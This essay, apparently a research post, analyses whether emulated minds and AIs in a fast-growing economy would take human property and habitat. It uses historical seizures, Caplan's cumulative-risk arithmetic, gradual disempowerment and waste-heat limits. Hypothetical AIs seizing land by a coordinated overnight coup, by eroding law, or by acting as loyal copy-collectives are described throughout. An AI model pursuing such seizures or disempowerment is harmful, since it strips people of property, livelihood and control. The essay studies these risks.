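This answer is not very convincing. Chickens are no threat to anyone, and people kill billions of them. Assadi's argument also doesn't depend on whether the victim would reciprocate. The argument is that AIs will spare humans because they worry about what stronger AIs will do to them later. By the same reasoning, humans who expect superhuman AI should stop eating meat, to set a good example. Filan thinks vegetarianism is more common among people who work on AI risk than among the public, but that most of them still eat meat.

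Assadi has two better replies. Most people have never considered that more powerful minds might judge them by how they treat animals, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming. Also, people want pigs for their bodies, but a human body contains very little that an AI could use.

AIs might still want the land humans live on. Sloths, mentioned briefly in the interview, are a closer comparison than pigs. People don't eat sloths or hate them, but they cut down forests where sloths live. Assadi notes that a sloth can't understand land ownership or negotiate for a reservation. Humans can do both, and they would own the land at the start.

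### War Communism and narrower seizures

Assadi's main evidence that attacks on property ruin an economy is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and tried to eliminate private trade. He says on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and urban wages by about two-thirds. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people.

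Wages matter here because most of Hanson's ems would own little, so they might not fear for their property but would have to fear for their wages. An em who earned just enough to run at human speed would have to slow to a third of that speed if her wages fell by two-thirds.

The attack on property was only one cause of the collapse. Russia was also fighting a civil war under a foreign blockade, and for long periods the government lost control of the regions that supplied its coal, oil and cotton. Drought then damaged the harvests of 1920 and 1921. Recovery began after Lenin allowed peasants to sell their crops again, but most of the fighting was also over by then.

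Ems who robbed only humans would be attacking a narrower group than the Bolsheviks, who attacked almost everyone's property at once, and governments have sometimes got away with narrower seizures. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's roughly 800 monasteries and took their land. Other landowners kept investing, and many bought monastic estates from the Crown, which gave them a strong interest in keeping the new arrangement. Many of the evicted monks received pensions that kept them from starving.

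Portugal is a better example for Assadi. The historian Pieter Emmer, whom Salib and Goldstein quote, describes how the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestors. Foreign merchants who had lent them money could not get it back and became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant. The damage spread because the victims owed money to other people. Humans in an em economy would mostly be lenders, so robbing them would cancel other people's debts. Robbing humans would spread fear in the same way only if they were also closely tied to em businesses as borrowers or partners.

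### The Tasmanians

Assadi argues that even conquerors seldom take everything. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family into nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. He also says that when the Mongols considered killing the Chinese and turning their country into pasture, Yelü Chucai dissuaded them by arguing that the Chinese would be worth more alive, as taxpayers. That argument would not help humans who produced nothing and whose land would yield more under solar panels.

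Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the stronger side. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many of its technologies. According to Assadi, the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. Settlers killed many Tasmanians in a brief war, and the government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where they gradually died out. He thinks humans would be safer because the gap in ability between them and AIs would be smaller at first, and the two would already share a system of property by the time it became large.

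The historical record does not support Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible. In the early 1830s, the colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the Tasmanians who were still free, and he persuaded many of them to leave for Flinders Island. In 1846, eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had not been taken prisoner but had freely given up their country after defending it. Of about 200 people sent to the island, 47 were still alive when the settlement closed in 1847. As Assadi acknowledges, the Tasmanians did not die out entirely. Tasmanian women who lived with seal hunters have descendants today.

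The Tasmanians could make an agreement but had no court in which to enforce it. This weakens Assadi's point about ability and strengthens his point about sharing a legal system. British law had never recognised the Tasmanians as owners, so settlers could graze sheep on the Tasmanians' hunting grounds without worrying about their own property deeds.

The law would protect humans at first, but ems might later take that protection away. German Jews in 1933, for example, were citizens who used the same courts and banks as other Germans and often had close friends and relatives among them. Over the next several years, the Nazi government took most of their property, largely by changing the law. Other Germans mostly kept their own property, many bought Jewish homes and businesses cheaply, and the economy did not collapse.

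Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology and says people don't usually fear this from AI. His argument applies to minds that weigh what they would gain from robbing humans against what they would lose. On the AXRP podcast, he does not rule out some AIs developing nationalist ideologies. AIs or ems that hated humans enough might accept the economic damage.

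## How competition could wear down legal protection

Competition between firms, political parties and countries could weaken the law a little at a time until ems could take human land, even if they never hated humans or agreed to rob them. Each change might look reasonable to the people who made it. Legal protection could also fail through a single seizure, or through rivalry between countries if those that free up human-held land grow faster than those that protect it.

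### A single seizure

Seizing land would require a coalition that controls the police, the banks and the land registry. The rest of the em economy would also have to accept the new owners, because stolen land is worth much less if no bank will lend against it. A 60-hour weekend lasts almost seven subjective years for an em running at 1,000 times human speed, so the plotters could rewrite the registry and settle disputes over who gets what before human courts reopened on Monday. Other ems would be much harder to surprise, because they think just as fast.

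Even a small chance of a seizure would soon add up, as Bryan Caplan argues on Econlib. He supposes that each em generation has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and concludes that the chance per calendar year is around 40%. The formula is

chance of at least one seizure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance in each generation and n is the number of generations. One generation passes safely with probability 1 − p, so all n pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n.

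Caplan doesn't give n, but his answer implies about 100 generations a year, which is the number the table uses. For an em at 1,000 times human speed, each generation would then last ten subjective years. If generations lasted 25 subjective years, there would be only 40 in a calendar year, and the risk would be 18%.

| Chance per em generation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
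| 0.05% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 5% | 99.4% | 99.996% | Almost certain |

A forty-year-old human would have a 90% chance of keeping her property for another 40 years only if the risk of losing it in each em generation were no more than about 1 in 38,000.

Hanson replied that he could offer less reassurance than Caplan had thought, since he promises nothing beyond the year or two of the em era. Caplan answered that, by his calculation, humans were "likely to be wiped out" after one year. That overstates his result, since the risk passes 50% only after about 17 months, and people who lose their property do not necessarily die.

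Caplan chose a 0.5% chance of seizure per generation as an illustration. With ten-year generations, that means one seizure every 2,000 subjective years on average, a better record than most human governments have. In England, the Normans replaced nearly all the major landowners after 1066, and Henry VIII took the monasteries' land less than 500 years later. If em politics were as turbulent per subjective year as English politics, 0.5% would be too low.

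However, em politics might not always move as fast as ems think. Ems could debate a law for a subjective century in five weeks, but building a power station or moving an army would take them as long as it takes anyone else. If seizures mostly follow wars, bad harvests or shortages of materials, the risk depends more on how many calendar years pass than on how many em generations do.

### Would the risk stay the same?

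Caplan's formula assumes that every generation faces the same risk. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that em law is completely secure and a 50% chance that it has a 1% risk of failing in each generation. The average risk starts at 0.5%, as in Caplan's example, but the chance of a seizure within two years is 43% instead of 63%, and it never exceeds 50% over any period. Each generation without a seizure is some evidence that the law is secure.

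The risk might also fall over time, for instance because ems have less to gain from robbing humans as the human share of wealth shrinks. If it started at 0.5% per generation and halved every ten generations, the cumulative risk would stay below 10% however long the em economy lasted.

On the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. Guive Assadi agrees that this could happen and calls it somewhat concerning.

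Breaches could quickly become more frequent. Suppose the first breach has a 0.5% chance in each generation and every breach doubles the chance of another. The first would take two calendar years on average, the next one year, and the one after that six months. After about four years, there would be a breach in almost every generation.

A breach might take only part of what humans owned. If the risk stayed at 0.5% and each breach took a tenth, humans could expect to lose about 5% in a year. Someone whose investments double every month would hardly notice losing that much of her shares, but losing land is more serious because she can't grow more of it.

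### Changing the law in small steps

Lawmakers could make land useless to humans without cancelling anyone's deed. They would need a majority, and steps small enough that humans didn't fight them and other owners didn't feel threatened. Ems might spare human property for fear of losing their own, but that fear protects humans less from taxes and planning rules, because every owner already lives with both.

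A tax could force people to sell the land that feeds them. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the 2,000 square metres needed to feed one person could earn a landowner up to $44,000 a year under solar panels. If the tax office valued her land at that rent, a 10% tax would be $4,400 a year, more than the $3,650 she would otherwise spend on food. Unless she had other income, she would have to sell. American states avoid this problem by taxing farmland on its value as farmland, so a legislature could force many farmers out by ending that tax break.

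When the government takes land by compulsory purchase, it pays the owner, but the payment may not be enough to buy a replacement. If land prices double every month and the owner is paid three months after the valuation, she can buy only an eighth as much land as she lost. The legal grounds for such purchases are already broad. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a city force the sale of private homes for a development that the city hoped would bring jobs and tax revenue. A solar farm for a booming em city could easily meet that standard.

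A government might be able to rezone land without paying the owners anything. A council could ban farms and houses from a district and allow only solar panels and server halls. American courts rarely require compensation unless a rule destroys most or all of the land's economic value, and this rule would increase that value. The owners would become richer, but they could no longer live on their land or grow food there.

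Lawmakers could also change who counts as an owner. Suppose a new law cancels the title of anyone who fails to answer a notice within 30 days. If the law counts days as experienced by an em running at 1,000 times human speed, a human has about 43 minutes to answer. The rule applies to everyone, but in practice only humans and slow em retirees would lose their titles.

Waiting periods that run on calendar time would give humans a chance to object. If changes to the law on human land took effect only after 90 calendar days, a typical em would wait almost 250 subjective years. Ems might accept such a delay for rules about a small area of human land, but probably not for their other laws.

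### The Cherokee removal

The United States took Indigenous land partly by force and partly by methods like these. *Dams and tribal land loss in the United States* reports that settlers and the government acquired over two billion acres through laws, treaties, purchases and seizures. In 1887, Congress began a policy of splitting reservations into private plots and selling the "surplus" land to outsiders. Tribes held about 138 million acres that year and about 48 million by 1934. The first owners could not sell their plots for 25 years, but in 1906 Congress let officials end that protection early. Plots became taxable once the protection ended, and many families lost theirs because they couldn't pay the tax.

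In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land that they had not given up. The Cherokees went on to adopt a written constitution, print a newspaper and run farms much like those of their white neighbours. Assadi presents this as a success for Thomas Jefferson's policy of persuading Indigenous peoples to farm more intensively so that they would need less land.

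White settlers moved onto Cherokee land anyway, especially after prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. Georgia declared that its own laws applied in Cherokee territory, barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in court, and gave away their land in a lottery. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force there, but neither the state nor President Andrew Jackson acted on it. Three years later, a small group of Cherokees who did not speak for their government signed away all Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. In 1838 soldiers drove out most of those who remained. By a common estimate, around 4,000 of roughly 16,000 people died.

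Assadi argues that the removal was bad policy even for the United States. He blames it on Jackson's racism and the government's inability to keep settlers out, and says other tribes became much less willing to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. The war to remove the Seminoles from Florida cost at least $30 million, six times what the treaty promised the Cherokees.

However, a policy can be irrational for a country and still suit the people who push for it. Georgia's lottery winners got cheap land, while the whole country supplied the money and soldiers for the wars. The removal doesn't seem to have made white investors fear that they would be next either, since the federal government sold a record 20 million acres of land in 1836.

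Jefferson's alternative would also have taken most of the land. On AXRP, Assadi describes it as a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left the tribes with about a tenth of their land, and he calls it economically rational but not necessarily just. Humans in an em economy might get a similar offer to give up their fields and grow wheat indoors. The solar panels needed would cover about 7.5% of the land that an average diet uses now. People could live this way, but they would depend on lamps, pumps and a government that had already made them move.

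*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and McConnell, 2021) compares tribes' historical lands with what they hold today. *Indigenous Peoples* reports the paper's estimates that tribes have lost 98.9% of their combined land and that 42.1% of tribes have lost all recognised claims to land. Tribes that still exist hold on average 2.6% as much land as they once did, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Beyond ‘Trail of Tears’*. *Envisioning environmental equity* notes that the government and settlers moved tribes an average of 239 kilometres, to places with more very hot days and less rain.

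These figures are uncertain, and the records in Farrell et al. probably understate how much land the tribes originally had. Disease also emptied much of the continent, so broken promises explain only part of the loss. A loss on the same scale would leave humans with 1.1% of the world's ice-free land, or about 170 square metres each, which is too little for a wheat field but just enough for the solar panels needed to grow wheat indoors. Losing 98.9% over three centuries requires a steady loss of only about 1.5% of the remaining land a year, and an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience three centuries in less than four calendar months.

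### When governments no longer need people

The Cherokees could not vote in Georgia, and the state had little use for their labour, taxes or military service. Biological humans would start an em era with the vote, but they might not keep it or get much from it. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a possible "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. People now influence institutions directly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because institutions can't function without them. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over human work.

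David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, applies this to democracy in an interview with Wilbin. He argues that competition, rather than moral progress, led governments to give ordinary people power. Nations that educated their citizens and gave them a say built more productive economies and better armies, and other nations had to keep up. If machines do the work and the fighting, that pressure disappears.

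Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil money instead of taxing workers. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Most of their citizens live fairly well on subsidies and government jobs but have little say in government, and many humans in an em economy would gladly accept the same arrangement.

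But Gulf rulers still have reasons to keep their citizens content. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new benefits. An em government might have much less to fear from human protests. The token tax paper recommends passing tax laws before governments lose the incentive to do so. Such a tax would help humans at first, but a later government could repeal it.

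Giving ems the vote would quickly leave humans with little influence. Among a trillion ems, 8.3 billion humans would have 0.8% of the votes, and a party could win by paying for more copies of its supporters. If only humans could vote, they would be trying to rule a majority of ems that ran the police and the power stations. Humans would also be slow to respond, since a typical em would experience 4,000 years between elections held four years apart.

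*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Kulveit paper, disputes the economic part of the argument on the grounds that humans would still own capital after their wages disappeared. If copying kept AI wages at subsistence, humans' income from that capital could far exceed what AIs earned. If AIs earned more than subsistence, governments could tax them at over 50% and give the money to humans.

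Such a tax would be harder to impose on Hanson's ems, who earn only enough to keep running. In the contract lawyer example, that is $3,900 a year, so clients would have to pay $7,800 under a 50% tax. The $15 billion clients spend each year would then support about 1.9 million lawyers instead of 3.85 million. Humans would collect $7.5 billion a year, but ems could blame the tax for halving their number, and any who could vote would have a strong reason to repeal it.

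The notes' more important objection is that a few humans would probably end up with power, rather than all humans losing it. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and these leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. The notes put the chance of all humans losing power, if engineers can make AI do what people want, at about a tenth of the chance of extreme concentration of power among humans, or of a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

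That might save human control without saving a human habitat. In the worst case, the notes suggest, leaders could upload themselves or wait in a bunker while fierce competition went on outside. Neither would do much for the billions of people without a bunker. The notes also argue that the problem would develop gradually, so people could deal with it along the way. But a change that took several centuries for an em society might leave humans only a few months to respond.

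*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. If ems or AI systems stayed worse than humans at some essential jobs, governments would still need people to do them, and those people would have some power if they could strike.

### An economy without human owners or customers

In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines an economy of algorithms that could grow out of ordinary business decisions. He takes the idea from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, who is known for welcoming runaway economic growth. His example is an electric-car battery company. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer wants to drive her child to football.

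The company replaces the workers with robots, the inventor with a design algorithm and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Banks that lend only to increase their own value then replace the shareholders who want yachts, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other factories. The company still grows and trades, but it no longer has shareholders or customers who want anything for themselves.

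Alexander doesn't adequately explain why humans would lose their place as owners as well as their jobs. Companies can't fire their shareholders the way they can fire their workers. Humans would stop being owners only if they sold their shares, spent their wealth, lost the gains from growth to new firms, or lost their rights through changes in the law. Each of these is possible, but the profit motive alone doesn't guarantee any of them.

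Ems' human wants would slow this process, but Alexander worries that ems would lose those wants. Hanson expects people to make small changes to em minds, and Alexander thinks employers would soon give ems the equivalent of constant stimulants or take control of the parts of their brains that produce pleasure. An em who could think only about her task would still buy electricity, but she would not care whether a judge treated a human farmer fairly. Alexander has no evidence that employers would go this far, though competition would reward any change that produced more work for the same upkeep.

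### Countries that race each other

A country that wanted to protect human land might still fear falling behind its neighbours. This fear could undermine the law only if no world government set common rules, ems and their money could move between countries, and protecting humans slowed growth enough to matter.

Taking land from humans would give a country little while its economy was growing fast. Suppose that land earns 5% of output and that humans hold half of it without adding to that output. A country that used their half for production would raise its output by about 3.5%. If the economy doubles every month, growth would add as much in a day and a half. Even if energy were so scarce that output rose in proportion to the land under solar panels, taking the humans' half would only double output, which growth would do in a month. The pressure to take land would be greater after growth had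 stopped, because even a small gain would then last.

Paying humans a share of output could cost more than a fixed payment. If two countries started with economies of equal size, and one reinvested everything and doubled every month while the other spent a tenth of its growth on its human citizens, the first economy would be 2.3 times as large as the second after one year and 5.3 times as large after two. A fixed payment that covered only food and housing would soon become too small to affect growth, so humans might be safer if they asked for less.

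Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who co-wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, worries that if democracies made AI too hard to use, an "AI Somalia" with minimal taxes and no controls could become the centre of growth. He thinks an early lead could be hard to reverse. Sub-Saharan Africa was richer per person than China in 1960, but China opened up sooner and built clusters of firms and expertise that African countries could not copy now even with ideal policies.

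Patel also argues that AIs would have a reason to stay, because humans start with the factories, power contracts and computers. AIs that work with humans should therefore grow faster than AIs that set up alone in the desert. Americans with six-figure incomes already give up about a fifth of their pay to support the old, and few emigrate to avoid it. Patel thinks AIs would accept similar taxes, though they might leave if the rate were 99%.

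This works best early on, while humans own nearly everything. Countries might compete to attract human investors by promising them secure property. In the earlier example, humans hold 2.4% of all wealth after two years. By then, a country would gain more by pleasing the ems who own the rest. A commenter on Patel's post adds that groups rarely, if ever, keep their political power after losing all their economic power, and gives the European aristocracy as an example.

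### Copies that act as one

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's goals. Their first advantage would be productivity. A firm could save an em's state when she is most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could make ems several times as productive, but only ems who don't mind being deleted would cooperate. When wages barely cover hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

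Superorganisms could also trust their own members. A group could test copies of one saved mind in staged situations until it knew their loyalties, then staff a whole army with copies of that mind. It would replace each soldier with a fresh copy before the soldier's values could drift. Ems like these could act together without contracts or courts, so humans could no longer rely on distrust among ems for protection.

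In Shulman's example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a disaster, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its population with captured resources and might regard the losses as routine, but biological humans on either side would have no backups.

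He expects countries that ban superorganisms to come under pressure too. If economies double every few weeks, a country that allows superorganisms could soon dominate the rest. Other countries might drop their bans to keep up, or the leading country might disarm them.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups such as teams and firms, but much less in nations. Keeping values the same across a large group takes a lot of resources. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind, so a group that kept returning to a single saved copy would innovate less.

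Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. An em could agree, before anyone copies her, that the copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay. She could accept those terms without being devoted to a superorganism. Hanson grants that copies with the same training would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason for such cooperation to spread to a whole civilisation.

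His objections make a single worldwide superorganism look unlikely, but much smaller groups of copies acting together could threaten human property. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people. If ten families of copies made up most of a country's voters and each family voted together, agreement among the ten would be enough to change the law.

Loyal copies could also protect humans. Shulman suggests that they could enforce a liberal constitution, or that rival groups could form joint teams to check that everyone kept a treaty. If the first em police officers cared about humans, and every later officer started from the same saved minds, that concern would not fade over thousands of subjective years, and the risk in Caplan's formula might stay very low. But the same method would preserve a bad police force just as well, so Shulman wants people to choose and test the first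 ems carefully.

### What might hold the law in place

Assadi suggests on AXRP that AIs might police one another, because an AI that robs humans weakens a system they all use. He says the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan points out that the country would have had difficulty policing its own president. Em police could probably stop a rogue company from bulldozing a farm, but if the legislature had rezoned the land, they would have no crime to investigate.

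Humans could also threaten to do damage. Assadi notes that insurgents have often inflicted heavy losses on much stronger enemies, and Filan adds that the more valuable the AIs' property becomes, the more humans could destroy. But AIs might get better at guarding it. Sabotage would also give them a reason to attack humans, and Assadi is not at all optimistic about how humans would fare after a campaign of terrorism against AIs.

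Investors can punish a government by leaving. When Venezuela took control of its large foreign-run oil projects in 2007, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips pulled out, and the country's oil output collapsed over the following years, though mismanagement and later American sanctions also contributed. In a fast-growing em economy, a country that lost its investors for even a few months would fall far behind.

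Investors leave when they think their own property is at risk. When Venezuela took property from international companies, others could easily imagine the same happening to them. But when Georgia took land from the Cherokees, white buyers kept coming. Em investors might likewise see a seizure of human farms as no threat to their own property. Human investors could move their money abroad, but not their land.

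Humans could give ems a stake in human land by putting it into companies with em shareholders, or by using it as collateral for loans from em pension funds. If a government seized the land, ems would then lose money too. But em shareholders would want the companies to earn as much as possible, so they would vote to evict the farmers once solar panels earned more than wheat.

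## Heat and pollution that property rights do not stop

A farmer can keep her land and still lose her habitat, because she doesn't own the wind that crosses her fields, the river upstream or the climate. An em city could repay its loans and respect everyone's property deeds, yet still warm the planet until her crops failed. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people whom the polluter does not compensate.

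Fear of setting a precedent would not restrain polluters, even if it restrains thieves as Assadi expects. A power station that warms the air by a thousandth of a degree does not take anyone's title to property, so it gives other owners no reason to fear losing theirs.

Polluters have sometimes stopped because they suffered from the pollution too. In the hot summer of 1858, the Thames stank so badly of sewage that members of Parliament, who met beside it, took only about 18 days to pass a law to pay for new sewers. Ems don't breathe, so an em parliament could ignore air pollution that harms humans.

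### What ems would lose if the biosphere died

Ems need cooling, but they could get it on a much hotter planet. Hanson expects em cities to control their own temperature, dust and humidity, as computer rooms do now, with cooling pipes filling about half the city's volume. Suppose a city takes in seawater at 10°C and pumps it out near boiling. If the sea warmed by 12°C, many humans would die, but the city would only have to pump about 15% more water, which ems would barely notice.

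Rising seas or stronger storms could damage em cities. But Hanson expects em buildings to go up quickly from standard parts, brace one another against the wind, and be replaced sooner than ours. A city that already replaces its buildings often could rebuild them on higher ground.

Ems do not need oxygen, soil or crops. A few parts per thousand of carbon monoxide in the air can kill a person within an hour, but a server would keep running. Chip factories use gases such as sulphur hexafluoride, which warms the planet over 20,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Ems would have little reason of their own to fix a leak of these gases.

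Waste heat would harm rivers long before it warmed the whole planet. A high-rise housing a billion of Hanson's tiny ems would give off 16 gigawatts of heat, enough to warm the entire Rhine by about 1.7°C. Cooling the building by evaporation instead would take about 6.5 cubic metres of water a second, as much as nearly four million people use at home.

The first ems would remember forests and beaches and might want to save them, but they could satisfy much of that wish cheaply, since one virtual forest could serve a million ems. In his 1994 essay, Hanson pictures tiny ems living among tiny trees, under an artificial sun that rises about 260 times a day. In *The Age of Em*, ems spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds, while the physical objects around them look harsh and functional.

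Selection might not remove a love of nature, since an em can feel fond of the Amazon without giving up wages or growth. But selection would work against ems who gave up either to protect the real forest. Ems might still give to charity, but Hanson expects them to care most about stopping the theft and enslavement of minds.

Some firms would have a commercial incentive to protect the biosphere because their customers and owners live in it. Others would protect it only if the law made pollution expensive. The commercial incentive would weaken as the human share of wealth fell, and the legal incentive would depend on courts and legislatures acting in time.

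### How hot the Earth would get

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a train or a computer. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, within two hundred years this heat would be comparable to the energy arriving from the sun.

Waste heat is still tiny. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, divide the world's energy use of about 20 terawatts by the Earth's surface area and get 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that humans have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. Six doublings of energy use would bring waste heat to about the same level.

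A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, so the Earth warms until it gets rid of the extra. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, Balbi and Lingam's model gives

warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is waste heat in watts per square metre. The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15°C, and it absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre.

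This formula leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice and the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' best estimate is that this eventually warms the planet by 3°C. The formula gives only 1.2°C for the same amount of heat. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the planet responds to waste heat as it does to carbon dioxide.

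| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming by the formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8°C | 2°C |
| 8 | 10 | 3°C | 8°C |
| 9 | 21 | 6°C | 16°C |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C | Over 30°C |
| 12 | 165 | 40°C | Too far outside experience to estimate |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 6°C of rapid warming might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. With 12°C of warming, heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. With about 42°C, the planet could start losing its water to space.

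They calculate that energy use growing by around 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years. An em economy would reach that point after the same number of doublings, but it could double much faster. If its energy use doubled every month, waste heat would exceed the heating caused by doubled carbon dioxide in the seventh month and reach 41 watts per square metre in the tenth.

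The temperature would lag behind the economy's heat output because the sea warms slowly. If all the heat mixed into the top 70 metres of the ocean, ten months of energy use doubling every month would warm that water by less than 1°C. If energy use then stayed level, the next year would add about another 5°C, and land would warm faster than the sea. The lag would give humans some extra time, but it would also hide the danger, because people would have felt little of the warming by the time the economy was producing enough heat to make much of the planet deadly.

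Fossil fuels would make matters worse. If their use doubled every month from today's level, known reserves would last less than ten months, and burning them all would roughly double the carbon dioxide now in the air. Ems would then need another source of energy.

### How much time the technical fixes would buy

Producing less heat per unit of output lets the economy grow further before it reaches the same temperature. Halving the heat allows one more doubling of the economy, and cutting it a thousandfold allows ten. The sunshade figure below is the extra growth possible before the formula gives 12°C of warming.

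| Change | Doublings gained |
|---|---|
| Half as much energy for each unit of output | 1 |
| Ideal solar panels in place of nuclear power | 1.7 |
| A sunshade that blocks a third of all sunlight | 1.5 |
| A thousandfold gain in efficiency across the whole economy | 10 |
| Expansion into the rest of the solar system | 31 |

Zhu and Zhu argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) that AI could save far more energy than it uses. Finding the best routes for the world's large cargo ships might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. But even if AI eliminated all 20 terawatts that humans now use, an economy using 20 terawatts of its own would cancel the saving the next time it doubled. Zhu and Zhu expect growth to consume most savings unless somebody limits it.

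More efficient computers also would not reduce the heat from smelting and transport. If computing used 90% of all energy and became a thousand times more efficient, total heat would fall only about tenfold, and 3.3 doublings of the economy would cancel that reduction.

Reversible computing could cut the heat from computers a great deal. An ordinary computer constantly erases data, and physics sets a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases. Real machines give off far more than the minimum. A reversible computer avoids most erasures by running its intermediate steps backwards once it has an answer. It also has to switch gently. At half the speed, each step gives off about half the heat, but the owner then needs twice as many machines to do the same work. For a fixed amount of computing,

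yearly cost = h × n + e ÷ n

where n is the number of machines, h is the yearly cost of each, and e ÷ n is the bill for energy and cooling. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal. This fits Hanson's estimate that ems with reversible hardware would spend about as much on renting it as on energy and cooling.

If half of all spending on ems goes to energy and cooling, doubling total spending at a constant energy price doubles both energy use and heat, however efficient the machines are. Cheaper hardware would let ems do more thinking per joule, but they would use the saving to think more. Reversible computing would therefore protect the climate only if something else limited energy use or made it expensive.

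Zhu and Zhu call solar power thermodynamically safe because it redirects heat that was already arriving. Balbi and Lingam point out that dark panels also absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. In their ideal case, panels heat the planet 30% as much as a reactor supplying the same power. Real panels can add more heat than that. Suppose a desert reflects a third of the sunlight that reaches it, while panels reflect a tenth and turn 20% into electricity. Each square metre of panel then adds about 46 watts of heat and supplies 40 watts of power. Covering all barren land this way would add about 2.5 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. Panels that replaced dark forest would add much less heat but would destroy the forest.

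Ems could cool the planet by blocking sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. To cancel the heat of ten doublings, they would have to block about 17% of sunlight. Eleven doublings would require blocking 35%, and twelve would require 69%, which would leave little light for crops.

Space offers industry by far the most room. In an interview by Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth. According to the interview's introduction, waste heat is the Earth's hardest limit to engineer around and is expected to push industry off the planet. Shulman's energy budget for the Earth is about a million watts per person, or 16 watts per square metre. Generating that much energy with nuclear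 power would warm the planet by about 5°C even without feedbacks, so industry would need to leave well before using the whole budget.

Leaving Earth quickly would be difficult, because computers in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it. At room temperature, each gigawatt needs about one square kilometre of two-sided radiator, so 20 terawatts would need an area slightly larger than Wales. Hardware running near the boiling point of water would need less than half that area.

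Zhu and Zhu add that a computer in orbit has to run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch. A large methane-fuelled rocket releases roughly 500 megajoules for every kilogram it puts into orbit. If each kilogram keeps 100 watts of computing off the Earth, it makes up for its launch in about two months. But if the fleet doubled every month, the launches would release about 130 watts for each kilogram already in orbit, so the Earth would be hotter than if the computers had stayed on the ground. Factories built from asteroids or moon rock would avoid this problem once they were set up.

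Slower growth gives people longer to respond, though it doesn't raise the limit. Forethought thinks today's physical technology could support a doubling every year, so ten doublings would take ten years instead of ten months. Even ten years is short by the standards of past treaties. Scientists first warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit those chemicals 13 years later.

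### Suing the polluter

People whose land becomes unlivable could sue for nuisance, the legal term for interfering with someone's use of their property. These suits work best when one polluter harms a few neighbours. But Georgetown Law's *Generative AI's Other Environmental Problem* notes that environmental harms often have many causes and appear far from their source.

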